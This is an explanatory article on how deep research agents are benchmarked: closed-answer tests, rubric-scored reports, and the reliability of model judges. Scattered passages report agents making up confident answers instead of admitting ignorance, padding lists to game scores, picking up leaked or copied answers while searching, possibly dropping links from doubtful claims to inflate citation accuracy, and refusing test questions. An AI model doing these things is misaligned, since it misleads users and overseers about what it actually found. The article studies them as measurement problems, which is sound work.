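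In one prompt, someone looking for a new city asks the system to start with cities where the average house price was below £200,000 in a 2023 index. It must then keep the five English ones with the most green space, keep the three of those with the highest employment, and remove any that introduced a clean air zone before 2024. Each filter depends on the previous one, so a single wrong house price can put the wrong city in the final list.

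Gemini 2.5 Flash judges which returned items match the reference list. Each response then counts as exactly right, completely wrong, partly right, or right but with extra items. If the correct list has three cities and the agent returns those three and a fourth, its recall is 100%, its precision is 75% and its F1 score is 86%, but the response does not count as exactly right. Gupta and colleagues use the term "hedging" for adding doubtful items to avoid missing correct ones.

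| System | Exactly right | Completely wrong | Right plus extras | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research agent | 66.1% | 10.0% | 10.3% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 65.2% | 14.1% | 8.1% | 79.0% |
| o3 Deep Research | 44.2% | 20.1% | 11.7% | 66.5% |
| o4-mini Deep Research | 40.4% | 24.2% | 7.8% | 61.8% |

The remaining responses were partly right. The two leading systems are too close to separate on exact answers, but GPT-5 Pro was completely wrong more often. In one case, it found an Excel file that seemed to contain all the data, reported that it could not open the file, and stopped. Google's agent also found the file but continued with other sources and got part of the answer. On a prompt about freight volumes, Google's agent found the right countries but could not find exact figures, so it estimated them and ranked the countries wrongly.

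Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell a well-researched list from one that is correct by luck, because they score only the result. They also give every item on a list the same weight, so missing a major entry lowers the score as much as missing a trivial one. Google created both the benchmark and the winning agent, and it owns Kaggle, which ran the tests.

DeepSearchQA comes closest of the four to what a report requires, because an agent loses marks for what it leaves out. But the prompt gives every criterion, and the agent does not have to explain why any of them matters.

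### Scores from 2025 to late 2026

In the table below, the HLE scores are for systems with tools. The GAIA score for Gemini 3.5 Flash comes from Princeton's *Provider* page on Google's models. The September scores come from the table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, which also covers Anthropic's models.

| Published | System | GAIA | HLE | BrowseComp | DeepSearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
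| February 2025 | OpenAI's deep research agent | 67.4% | 26.6% | – | – |
| December 2025 | Google's Deep Research agent | – | 46.4% | 59.2% | 66.1% |
| April 2026 | Google's Deep Research Max | – | 54.6% | 85.9% | 93.3% |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | – | 64.5% | 88.0% | – |
| June 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | – | – | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | 57.2% | 91.5% | – |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | – | 63.6% | 90.8% | – |
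| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 65.0% | – | – |

BrowseComp scores rose quickly. Google's score increased by almost 27 points in just over four months, and a team of agents running on Claude Mythos 5 had reached 93.3% by June 2026. The test now has little room left to separate the best systems. GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 90.4%, is about 14 questions out of 1,266. HLE still has room, but systems rank differently on it. GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Claude Opus 5 on BrowseComp and more than six points behind it on HLE, which fits the view that the two benchmarks test different abilities.

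The companies have mostly stopped including GAIA in their announcements. OpenAI put it near the top of its deep research launch announcement in 2025, but GAIA is not among the roughly 40 tests listed in its September 2026 announcement.

The later rows also give scores for models, and a deep research product may behave differently. OpenAI reports the best result across effort levels and warns that the ChatGPT version may give slightly different output because its instructions and tools differ. Haas and Tadepalli presented the April results as a leap in performance by Deep Research Max, but SiliconANGLE's *Google launches AI research agents powered by Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) credited the BrowseComp score of 85.9 to the underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the model gets the same score without the agent built around it, we can learn little from the score about what the agent adds.

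Whether any of these scores predicts the quality of a report is a separate question, which a later section takes up.

### What blurs the scores

Some of HLE's reference answers are wrong or disputed. Its reviewers did not have to verify a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes. Phan and colleagues later had experts audit samples of 200 questions, and finally estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the reference answers. The rate was about 18% in biology, chemistry and health, or 25% if one expert's disagreement was enough to count. A disputed answer is not always wrong, since some reviewers had missed an old paper that settled the matter. Even so, a system with perfect knowledge might score well below 100%, and a gap of a few points between models could come from the disputed questions alone.

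The questions also change. OpenAI described HLE in February 2025 as a test of more than 3,000 questions, but the final set has 2,500. Phan and colleagues report that removing searchable questions made little difference to model scores, so the early results are probably still roughly comparable. DeepSearchQA's prompts stay the same, but a correct answer can become outdated when a website changes its figures.

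Leaks are a bigger problem for agents than for models without tools, because an agent can come across the answers while searching. In 2025, OpenAI found GAIA's answers widely available online and blocked several sites during its test. Anthropic went further with HLE. According to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web summary of its results for Claude Mythos Preview, the company blocked known pages that discuss the questions. Another Claude model then read every transcript for signs that the agent had retrieved an answer from such a page, and Anthropic marked the confirmed cases as wrong. Other testers may be less strict, and scores obtained with different blocklists are not quite comparable. Blocking pages also does nothing about answers that a model saw in training. For that reason, GAIA's researchers withheld the answers to 300 questions, and HLE's designers kept a private set.

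Agents are also harder to compare when they use different search tools. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) points out that most studies rely on commercial search services whose workings outsiders cannot inspect. One agent may beat another because it has a better search engine. BrowseComp-Plus avoids this problem by giving every agent the same fixed search system.

GAIA scores also depend on the software around the model and on the model's reasoning setting. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran 14 models on GAIA's 165 public validation questions, using two different agent programs. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 58.2% at its low reasoning setting in one program, which cost $73, and 55.8% at its high setting in the other, which cost $185. Within a single program, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 56.4% at its normal setting and 64.2% at its high one. A setting that an advertisement may not mention can therefore change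 a score by about eight points.

Companies can also raise a score by running the system several times on each question. OpenAI's agent scored 67.4% on GAIA with one attempt and 72.6% when the company combined 64 attempts. On DeepSearchQA, Google's agent gave exactly the right list 67% of the time with one attempt and 86% with eight. A user who sends one request gets the single-attempt performance.

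DeepSearchQA's two main measures can give very different scores. The same Google agent scores 66.1% for exact lists and 81.9% for F1, so Deep Research Max's 93.3% can be compared with a competitor's figure only if both use the same measure.

Scores also depend on how a test treats refusals. In June 2026, *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that Claude Fable 5 had refused 9% of HLE's questions in an independent test and scored 53%. Claude Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model, answered the questions it refused, so the score partly reflects that model's answers. In tests that counted refusals as failures, Claude Fable 5 ranked much lower.

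Plain accuracy scores a wrong guess the same as an admission of ignorance. Suppose two agents each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. For the other 40, one makes up answers and the other reports that it could not find them. Both score 60%, although the second is far safer to rely on. Guessing always gives a higher expected score than admitting ignorance, since even a 5% chance of being right is better than a certain zero. DeepSearchQA has the same flaw. On a single-answer prompt, it grades an agent that concludes no answer exists as "completely wrong", the same as an agent that names the wrong thing.

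Phan and colleagues measured calibration on Humanity's Last Exam by asking each model for a confidence score with each answer, then comparing the scores with how often the model was right. A well-calibrated model is right about half the time when it gives 50% confidence. The models they tested had calibration errors of 73% to 89%, so they usually gave wrong answers with high confidence. OpenAI's launch table for deep research listed only accuracy.

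Newer models still often guess instead of declining to answer. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, measures this with a benchmark that records how often each model gives an answer to the questions it does not get right. The rate was 72.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 63.6% for Claude Fable 5. The two models tied on the benchmark's overall index, which penalizes wrong answers, but Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher on HLE, which does not.

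## What makes a report good and how report benchmarks score it

An answer to a closed question is either right or wrong, but a report can be good in some ways and bad in others. Anyone who scores reports has to decide which qualities count and how much each is worth. Most report benchmarks cover some or all of these six:

- Coverage: the report contains the facts and analyses that a good answer needs.
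- Factual accuracy: its claims are true.
- Citation support: each linked page backs up the claim beside it.
- Sound analysis: the conclusions follow from the evidence.
- Obedience to the request: the report answers what the user asked, within the limits the user set.
- Readable presentation: the intended reader can follow the report and find things in it.

### One quality without another

In the hydrogen bus trial from the earlier example, the buses had a range of 350 km in summer and 240 km in January. Suppose the trial took place in a nearby city and the manufacturer promises 350 km all year in its brochure. The official has asked which kind of bus to buy. Each invented passage below has one quality and lacks another.

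| Passage | Has | Lacks |
|---|---|---|
| "Hydrogen buses cost €600,000 and run 350 km all year. Battery buses cost €450,000 and run 250 km. Diesel buses cost €250,000 and run 600 km." | Coverage of all three options | Accuracy, since the hydrogen range falls in winter |
| "Range drops to 240 km in January." (link to the brochure) | Accuracy | Citation support, since the brochure has no winter figure |
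| "The buses run 350 km in all weathers." (link to the brochure) | Citation support | Accuracy, since the brochure is wrong |
| "Repair bills in the nearby city fell by a fifth after it bought hydrogen buses, so they need less repair than diesel ones." | Accurate facts | Sound analysis, since the city replaced 15-year-old buses with new ones |
| "Over 12 years, hydrogen buses cost 30% more than diesel and battery buses 5% more. The choice is for the council." | Sound analysis | Obedience, since the official wanted a recommendation |
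| "Hydrogen holds real promise, but the city should weigh the costs with care." | Readability | Coverage of anything the official needs |

A checker who only opens the links will reject the second passage, which is true, and accept the third, which is false. The last passage contains no errors, so only a test of coverage would show that it is incomplete.

Benchmarks group these qualities differently. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates what the user asked for from implicit requirements, which a well-informed person would expect even if the user did not ask for them. For example, an explanation of a medical treatment should mention side effects. Battery buses are another implicit requirement.

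*LifeSearch* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) separates reasoning from task success, which means settling the user's question. In its example, a user is choosing between two subscription plans on a budget of $25 a month. A report meets the reasoning requirement if it explains how Plan A's lower fee supports the recommendation, and the task success requirement if it concludes that Plan A fits the budget.

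### DeepResearch Bench: scoring against a reference report

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 open requests, half in Chinese and half in English. Experienced specialists wrote the requests, and the mix of topics matches that of 44,019 research requests that people had sent to a chatbot.

They score the reports with a method called RACE, short for Reference-based Adaptive Criteria-driven Evaluation. It covers four qualities, for which *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) gives short definitions. Comprehensiveness is coverage of the key areas without important gaps. Insight is analysis of causes, impacts and trends. Instruction following means keeping to the topic and answering the question directly, and readability means clear structure and fluent language. The scoring works as follows:

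1. A model judge reads the request and decides how much each of the four qualities should count. It does this several times, and the program averages the weights.
2. For each quality, the judge writes criteria specific to the request, with weights that add up to 1.
3. The judge reads the new report alongside a reference report and scores both on every criterion.
4. The program uses the weights to combine these scores into one total for each report.
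5. The final score is the new report's total divided by the sum of the two totals.

With invented marks out of ten, the calculation might look like this:

| Quality | Weight | New report | Reference report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.30 | 8 | 7 |
| Insight | 0.35 | 7 | 6 |
| Instruction following | 0.20 | 9 | 9 |
| Readability | 0.15 | 8 | 8 |
| Weighted total | | 7.85 | 7.20 |

The new report scores 7.85 / (7.85 + 7.20) = 0.522, which the leaderboard would show as 52.2. A score of 50 means that a report is as good as the reference. Perfect tens on every criterion would give only 10 / (10 + 7.20) = 0.581, or 58.1, so a gap of two or three points can reflect a large difference in quality.

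Du and colleagues added the reference because the judge tended to give uniformly high marks when it scored reports one at a time. They took the reference reports from the April 2025 version of Google's Gemini Deep Research. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat team, 2026) reprints the official leaderboard of 14 September 2026. The 2025 Gemini product scores 49.98 on it, close to the 50 expected when the judge compares reports from the same product. The leader, ATH-Voicepica-DeepResearch, scores 55.99, or about 27% more points than the reference.

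In RACE, one language model wrote the reference reports, and another writes the criteria and scores the reports being tested. Sharma and colleagues see a risk of circularity, because a model judge may reward reports that resemble what a model would write.

A bigger problem for someone who has to act on a report is that none of RACE's four qualities is factual accuracy. The judge works from the request, the criteria and the two reports, and does not look anything up. If a report stated that hydrogen buses run 350 km all year, it would lose marks only if the judge knew better or noticed that the reference report disagreed.

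### Checking the citations separately

Du and colleagues cover part of this gap with a second method, FACT (Factual Abundance and Citation Trustworthiness). A model extracts each linked statement in the report and its URL. If several statements repeat the same fact from the same page, it keeps only one. The program then downloads the text of each page, and the model decides whether the page supports the statement.

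FACT measures a report's citation accuracy and its number of effective citations. If a report has 40 linked statements, four of which are repeats, and the linked pages support 27 of the remaining 36, its citation accuracy is 27 / 36 = 75% and it has 27 effective citations.

Systems often rank differently on effective citations and citation accuracy. In the 2025 results, which are now out of date, Gemini Deep Research averaged 111 effective citations per report with an accuracy of 81%, while Perplexity's system averaged 31 with an accuracy of 90%. Gemini's reports gave readers far more material they could check, but also more links that did not support the claims they were cited for. Longer reports also tend to have more effective citations, so the LongCat team recommends reporting length alongside the citation count.

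FACT would accept the brochure passage above because the brochure contains the claim. FACT also ignores statements without links, so an agent could improve its citation accuracy by leaving links off doubtful claims.

### Counting the requirements a report meets

In most newer benchmarks, a model judge checks each report against a rubric for that request. The score is the total weight of the requirements met, divided by the total weight of all of them:

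score = Σ (*w* × *y*) / Σ *w*

Here *w* is the weight of a requirement, and *y* is 1 if the report meets it and 0 if it does not. Suppose the rubric for the bus request has three requirements:

- Compare hydrogen buses with battery buses (weight 1.0).
- State the range in winter (weight 0.6).
- Give the year of each price (weight 0.4).

A report that meets the first and third criteria scores (1.0 + 0.4) / (1.0 + 0.6 + 0.4) = 1.4 / 2.0 = 70%. A report that meets the second and third criteria scores only 50%, even though it also meets two of the three.

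The 70% is the share of the expected content, by weight, that the judge found, not the share of the report's statements that are true. The score also doesn't distinguish errors from omissions. LifeSearch instructs the judge to fail a requirement if the report does not address it or gets it wrong. A report that leaves out the winter range therefore scores the same as one that gives a false figure, although the false figure could lead the official to buy the wrong buses.

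This formula does not penalize false statements about anything outside the list. Some benchmarks address this by also listing faults, with negative weights. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a request to decide whether social media has done society more good than harm. A report earns 5 points for covering at least five areas of society and 3 for mentioning a law or regulation, and loses 4 for sweeping, uncited statements about mental health.

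Suppose a report covers the five areas, mentions no law and commits the fault in part. If the judge can give half marks, the report gets 5 − 2 = 3 of 8 possible points, or 37.5%. If the judge can only answer yes or no, "in part" counts as no, so the penalty disappears and the same report gets 62.5%. For ordinary requirements, yes-or-no scoring lowers the score instead, because a partly met requirement earns nothing. Gemini's system, the best in the original ResearchRubrics test, scored 67.7% with half marks and 61.5% without.

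Penalties can be large enough to erase a report's score. In *DRACO* (2026), researchers at Perplexity made 415 of the 3,934 criteria negative, with deductions of up to 500 points for the worst medical advice. If a report earns 200 of 250 possible points on a medical question, one dangerous recommendation can lower its total to −300, which the formula raises to zero. A doctor would probably grade it the same way, but the benchmark penalizes only the dangers that its experts thought to list.

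The wording of a requirement also determines what it tests. *LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025) includes a request about the size of the American market for business AI services. One checklist item is whether the report provides the market size for 2024 and 2025. A report with invented figures would meet it, so the item tests coverage and not accuracy. Under LifeSearch's rules, experts instead look up the fact and write it into the requirement. About 40% of its requirements name a specific value, event or document.

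Checklist items that state the expected fact can go out of date. Many LiveResearchBench requests call for information up to the day of the test, so they have no fixed answer. LiveResearchBench uses other methods for qualities that a checklist handles badly. For consistency, the judge looks for concrete errors and bases the score on how many it finds. For depth of analysis, it compares two reports and picks the better one. For citation accuracy, it checks pairs of statements and links.

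### LifeSearch: practical requests, 203 tasks

Two benchmarks from 2026 focus on practical needs. *DailyReport* covers daily search tasks, and researchers at the Chinese company Tencent published LifeSearch in October.

Crowd workers drafted the requests for LifeSearch. A language model then filtered them and removed instructions unrelated to research, such as saving a file. Experts split each request into smaller tasks, typically two to four, and added demands such as reconciling conflicting sources or admitting that evidence is missing. Finally, they rewrote each request as something a person might ask.

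The benchmark has 203 tasks, 102 in Chinese and 101 in English, in seven fields: companies, academic literature, financial markets, government policy and data, industry news, technical tools, and everyday facts. In one task, a student comparing two American universities wants the 2024–2025 tuition for out-of-state students and the grades and SAT scores of admitted students. The student wants official sources first and warnings about any gaps or conflicts. One requirement is to calculate the midpoint of the SAT range from its two ends instead of using a reported median. In another task, a planner wants five years of population figures for the Chinese city of Kunshan, with a note wherever the definitions changed.

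The same experts wrote 4,014 rubrics, or about 20 per task. Wang, Jin and colleagues use "rubric" to mean a single requirement, and each rubric has a weight between 0 and 1. Annotation took more than 4,500 hours.

The researchers ran 12 models in August 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Each model used the same agent program, with tools for searching, reading pages and running code, and attempted each task three times. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the reports. The team had chosen it by comparing several judges with human experts.

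| Model | Score | Steps per task | Characters per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.4% | 86 | 23,679 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.1% | 39 | 12,264 |
| Hy4 Preview | 49.7% | 40 | 9,959 |
| GLM-5.3 | 49.2% | 22 | 10,381 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 47.5% | 25 | 9,166 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 46.9% | 21 | 9,189 |
| Kimi-K3 | 45.8% | 19 | 7,832 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 43.1% | 24 | 12,089 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 41.9% | 12 | 7,576 |
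| Hy3 | 38.9% | 31 | 6,522 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.1% | 11 | 8,613 |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 34.7% | 18 | 10,256 |

The best model missed more than a third of the requirements by weight. It averaged less than 50% on 41 of the 203 tasks, and its scores by field ranged from 58% on everyday facts to 68% on academic literature. The models ran in a shared program, so the companies' own deep research products might do better or worse.

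Among the 12 models, those that took more steps generally scored higher. The rank correlation was 0.76, where 1 would mean that ranking the models by steps and by score gave the same order. Wang, Jin and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that extra searching caused the higher scores, since the models differ in many other ways.

Longer reports also tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.60. LifeSearch has no negative weights, so extra material can win points and seldom loses any. GPT-5.6 Sol's reports were nearly twice as long as the next longest, so part of its lead may come from length. But Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro scored almost seven points lower than Hy4 Preview, even though its reports were longer.

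In one of the three common failures the researchers describe, the agent stops to ask the user to clarify the request. Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes did this, although the agents' instructions told them not to. The test has no user to reply, so the run could end without a report. This failure is weak evidence about ordinary use, where a good question at the start can prevent a bad report.

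Reports can also fail by using information from the wrong period. One task called for a profile of a software project as it stood on 20 July 2026. DeepSeek-V4 Pro used figures from 21 August and disclosed this at the start of its report. The disclosure would have helped a real reader, but the report still failed the requirement on dates and scored 42% overall.

The most familiar failure is a fluent report that lacks required details. Hy4 Preview compared two modes of a tool for building AI applications and listed the ways to start each one, but it failed a requirement because it did not mention that two of the options cannot be combined. In a search for papers on growing winter wheat, the same model included one with "spring wheat" in its title.

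Wang, Jin and colleagues publish four graded reports as examples. The winter wheat report met 11 of 15 requirements, or 73%, but its weighted score was 58%. All four reports had weighted scores 12 to 17 percentage points below the share of requirements they met. They therefore tended to miss the requirements that annotators considered most important, although the researchers chose these examples and they may not be typical.

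### Report scores in 2026

The table compares LifeSearch with five other report benchmarks. Scores for systems from 2025 are there as history.

| Benchmark | First published | Tasks | Source of the requirements | Best 2025 system | Best 2026 system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | June 2025 | 100 | A model, for each request | 50.0 | 56.0 |
| LiveResearchBench | October 2025 | 100 | GPT-5, then expert checks | Below 74% | – |
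| ResearchRubrics | November 2025 | 101 | People only | 61.5% | 79.8% |
| DeepResearch Bench II | January 2026 | 132 | Articles by experts | 43.0% | 51.4% |
| DRACO | February 2026 | 100 | Experts with a model's help | 67.2% | 86.4% |
| LifeSearch | October 2026 | 203 | Experts | – | 63.4% |

The percentages cannot be compared across rows, because DeepResearch Bench gives scores relative to a reference and the others use rubrics of different strictness. Scores within a row can also depend heavily on the judge. According to Steel.dev, which collects published results, changing the judge moves DRACO scores by 10 to 25 points. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 on DRACO with another Claude model as the judge and reported 86.4%, while Perplexity tested its own system with a Gemini judge and reported 67.2%. DeepResearch Bench changed its judge from Gemini 2.5 Pro to GPT-5.5 in May 2026, and both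 of its figures in the table come from GPT-5.5.

What a score means also depends on where the requirements come from. Sharma and colleagues had people write all 2,593 from scratch, because they thought reviewers who started from a model's draft would be anchored to it. The writers were mostly people with a strong background in science or engineering rather than specialists in the subject of each request.

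The Perplexity team allowed its experts to use a model. It took its requests from Perplexity users who had been unhappy with an earlier answer, and it sent a task back for revision if its own product scored above 90%, which happened to about 45% of the tasks. The source of the requests and the revision rule made the benchmark harder for Perplexity's product in particular, so the product's first place is more impressive than it might seem for a company testing itself.

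For DeepResearch Bench II, a model extracted 9,430 requirements from articles by experts, and people revised them in more than 400 hours of review. An agent could find the original article online and copy it, so a requirement scores −1 if the report supports it by citing that article. The low scores may be partly due to the design, because a report has to include the facts that one expert chose, and another expert might have chosen others.

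In September 2026, the LongCat team also tested four deep research products on three of the benchmarks, including its own:

| Product (model) | DeepResearch Bench | DeepResearch Bench II | ResearchRubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat | 55.3 | 51.4% | 79.8% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 55.0 | 47.2% | 74.2% |
| Claude (Opus 5) | 53.4 | 48.2% | 72.9% |
| Gemini (Gemini 3.7 Flash) | 50.2 | 46.7% | 64.9% |

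LongCat's 0.3-point lead over ChatGPT on DeepResearch Bench is too small to be meaningful. The number of reports graded varied between products, and the LongCat team took Claude's ResearchRubrics score from an outside source. On the team's own private benchmark, ChatGPT came first by half a point.

Scores for separate qualities are more informative than totals. On DeepResearch Bench II, the four products met 81 to 87% of the requirements for presentation, but only 42 to 46% of those for finding the expected facts. Similarly, Perplexity's best system scored 90% for presentation on DRACO, but 68% for factual accuracy and 65% for citations. A reader who judges a report by how well it reads will therefore often overrate it.

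On ResearchRubrics, by contrast, the same four products scored 76 to 87% on explicit requirements but only 53 to 64% on communication. The communication scores may be low because the benchmark penalises faults such as wordiness, which a more lenient rubric would ignore. Systems have improved most clearly on implicit requirements. In 2025, Sharma and colleagues traced 45 to 50% of all failures to missed implicit requirements and poor synthesis of sources. LongCat now meets 80% of the implicit requirements, while Gemini's product meets 60%.

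The software around the model also makes a large difference to report scores. An earlier LongCat model scored 33.1% on DeepResearch Bench II when it searched in a simple loop and wrote the report directly, and 48.7% in the company's full system, where several agents plan the report, research its sections in parallel and then edit it. On DRACO, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 59.8% with basic search and code tools, and 70.5% inside Perplexity's product.

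Most of LongCat's gain came from the steps before editing. When the team removed editing, the score on DeepResearch Bench II fell only from 48.68% to 48.60%. Editing can still matter to readers, and in a separate test a model judge slightly preferred reports after several rounds of it. LongCat's reports beat the reference on every RACE quality except readability, where they scored 49.96, and the team acknowledges that they can be long, dense or repetitive. In one report on managing investments, an edited passage refers to "S1.5", a section number missing from the finished report's headings.

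## How far the report scores can be trusted

GPT-5.6 Sol scores 63.4% on LifeSearch, but that score depends on more than the quality of its reports. Experts chose the requirements, a model judged which ones each report met, and the highest-scoring model also wrote the longest reports. Researchers have tested how each of these factors affects scores, mostly on other benchmarks.

### Agreement between judges and people

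Wang, Jin and colleagues tested possible judges for LifeSearch before choosing one. They took one report on each of 20 tasks, and two or three experts independently marked each of the 402 requirements as met or unmet. The experts disagreed on 65 requirements and resolved those by discussion. The researchers then compared the final labels with the verdicts of four models in 11 settings.

The experts' agreement before the discussion was 0.715 on a measure called Cohen's kappa. Raw agreement flatters graders, because two people who tick boxes at random will agree some of the time. Kappa corrects for this:

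κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which two graders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two experts check 100 requirements for the bus report and agree on 85. If each expert passes 50 of them, they would agree on 50 by chance, so κ = 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70. If each passes 80, they would agree on 68 by chance, so κ = 0.17 / 0.32 = 0.53.

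The table gives six of the 11 settings. Each ran three times on the same reports.

| Judge | Reasoning | Accuracy | Same verdict in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | 84.3% | 98.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | High | 82.4% | 94.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | High | 81.4% | 94.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | High | 79.4% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | Off | 76.0% | 98.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Off | 75.6% | 99.0% |

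The most consistent judge was also the least accurate. Taking the majority verdict of three runs raised accuracy by at most 0.42 points, so the judges mostly made the same mistakes each time. Even the most accurate judge was wrong on about 63 of the 402 requirements, roughly as many as the experts had initially disagreed on, though not necessarily the same ones.

The same Gemini model did much better in another test. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 1,615 pairs of a deep research report and a single requirement. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best judge, with a balanced accuracy of 94.7, which is the average of the share of met requirements it marked as met and the share of unmet requirements it marked as unmet. That was about the same as the human annotators, who averaged 94.5 against the final labels.

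The tests used different reports and measures, but the wording of the requirements probably explains much of the gap in agreement. Peng and colleagues first removed about 6% of the requirements as ambiguous or impossible to check, such as a demand for the "most up-to-date" information with no date. Their two groups of annotators then agreed with a kappa of 0.808, higher than that of LifeSearch's experts. Requirements about reasoning remained harder than those about format, with GPT-5.4 scoring 95.1 on format and 86.4 on logic.

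Evidence from exam marking suggests that a judge needs an official answer more than detailed criteria. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had six inexpensive model settings grade answers to open-ended exam questions. Their reliability, meaning the share of the variation in scores that came from the answers rather than the judges, was 0.88 with the full rubric. It was 0.89 when Lin removed the detailed criteria but kept the official answer. Without the official answer as well, reliability fell to 0.63 and scores rose by about 7 points out of 100. By the same logic, a model can check whether a bus report gives the winter range as 240 km more reliably than whether it discusses winter range adequately. Most open requests have no official answer, so benchmark designers have to write the expected facts into the requirements.

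### Judging whole reports

LLM judges do worse when they have to grade a whole document. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduces LongJudgeBench, a set of 1,944 judging tasks on documents that average about 9,250 tokens. The tasks cover deep research reports, scientific surveys, creative writing, long chains of reasoning and medical reviews. Most of them measure accuracy by whether the judge ranks two documents in the same order as experts did.

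Accuracy averaged 56% across 32 combinations of model and instructions, while guessing between two documents would give about 50%. The best combination, Qwen3-Max with a reference text to compare against, reached 67%. The tested models were not the strongest of late 2026, but they included GPT-5.2 and Kimi-K2.6.

LongJudgeBench has two sets of deep research reports. On 200 plain-text reports from DeepResearch Bench, accuracy averaged 55% when the judge had only the request and the report, and 71% when it also had a rubric. On 640 newer reports with their original tables and layout, a rubric raised accuracy only from 42% to 48%. Accuracy on the newer reports may be below 50% partly because the scoring counts a missed tie as an error.

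In one of these tasks, a user asked how to simulate an external electric field in the chemistry program Gaussian when the orientation of the molecule is uncertain. The report was about 12,000 tokens long and covered the program's commands and related software, but it had only a few sentences on the orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. Chen and colleagues conclude that judges can mistake broad coverage for an answer to the question.

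The order in which a model sees two texts can also affect which one it prefers. When Chen and colleagues reversed the order of two pieces of creative writing, GPT-4o-mini changed its choice in 79% of pairs and Kimi-K2.6 in 11%. A careful benchmark therefore runs each comparison in both orders.

### Why rankings are steadier than single verdicts

LifeSearch's ranking of models agreed well with human rankings, even though its judge got about one verdict in six wrong. Annotators ranked reports by seven of the 12 models on 30 tasks without knowing which model wrote each report. The researchers compared the annotators' ranking with the ranking from the rubric scores, using two measures of rank correlation.

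Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of systems that two rankings order the same way, minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. Seven systems make 21 pairs. The two rankings ordered 19 the same way and two differently, so τ = (19 − 2) / 21 = 0.81. Spearman's rho is based on how many places each system moves between the rankings. Hy3 moved two places and two other models moved one place each, which gives 0.89. Both measures are 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

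These seven models were easy to rank because their full scores ranged from 37% to 63%. The order of neighbouring models was less reliable. In the 30-task study, the rubric scores put Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro ahead of Kimi-K3, and put Hy3 ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, but both orders were reversed over the full set of 203 tasks.

A fallible judge can still produce a sound ranking because its chance errors tend to average out over many verdicts. Suppose a judge gets each verdict right 84% of the time, whether the requirement is met or not. A report that meets 60% of its requirements will score about 0.84 × 60 + 0.16 × 40 = 56.8% on average, and one that meets 40% will score about 43.2%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to about 14, but the order stays the same. On a single report with 20 equally weighted requirements, chance errors typically move the score by about 8 points. Over LifeSearch's 4,014 requirements,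 they move it by about 0.6. So a 10-point gap between two reports on one request may be noise, but the same gap between two systems over the whole benchmark is unlikely to be.

This calculation assumes that the judge's errors are independent and do not favour any system. If the judge gives higher scores to a certain style, testing on more tasks will only make the biased result look more certain.

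*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) compared the judge's scores with experts' preferences on computer science questions. The experts read three reports at a time and awarded gold, silver and bronze. The correlation between the scores and the preferences was 0.40 for the ranking of six systems and only 0.25 for individual reports. Leaving out one system, Elicit, raised the system-level correlation to 0.70. The researchers suspect that reformatting Elicit's reports had put it at a disadvantage.

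The experts agreed with one another on 55% of pairs, and the judge agreed with them on 52%. Much of the disagreement concerned ties. With half credit for cases where only one expert called a tie, the experts' agreement rises to 83%. The experts also valued different things. One cared most about citations and another about relevance, so no judge could agree consistently with both. Agreement was also lower when experts assessed answers to questions they had written about their own research (57%) than when they assessed questions near their field (65%), so the judge came closer to an informed general reader than to a specialist.

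### Whether the list asks for the right things

Even a perfect judge would give a misleading score if the rubric left out important analyses. Wang, Wang and colleagues (October 2026) studied this problem in *RubricAtlas*, using 3,079 Chinese financial research reports from 64 institutions. They looked for questions that professional analysts repeatedly ask about the same kind of subject, instead of writing requirements for each request.

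The researchers sorted the analysts' reports into 99 types, such as reports on the operations of oil and gas producers. Language models broke each report into the questions it addressed, matched similar questions across reports on different firms, and turned the answers into requirements that name no firm or date. This produced 921 questions and 8,160 yes-or-no checkpoints. A typical question appears in 14 reports from nine institutions.

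One question about oil and gas producers asks which verifiable strengths give a firm an advantage over comparable firms, and whether that advantage can last. To answer it fully, a report has to name a strength and support it with figures, compare the firm with named competitors on the same measures, and examine what could preserve or erode the advantage. A report that uses an industry average instead of named competitors gets no credit for the comparison.

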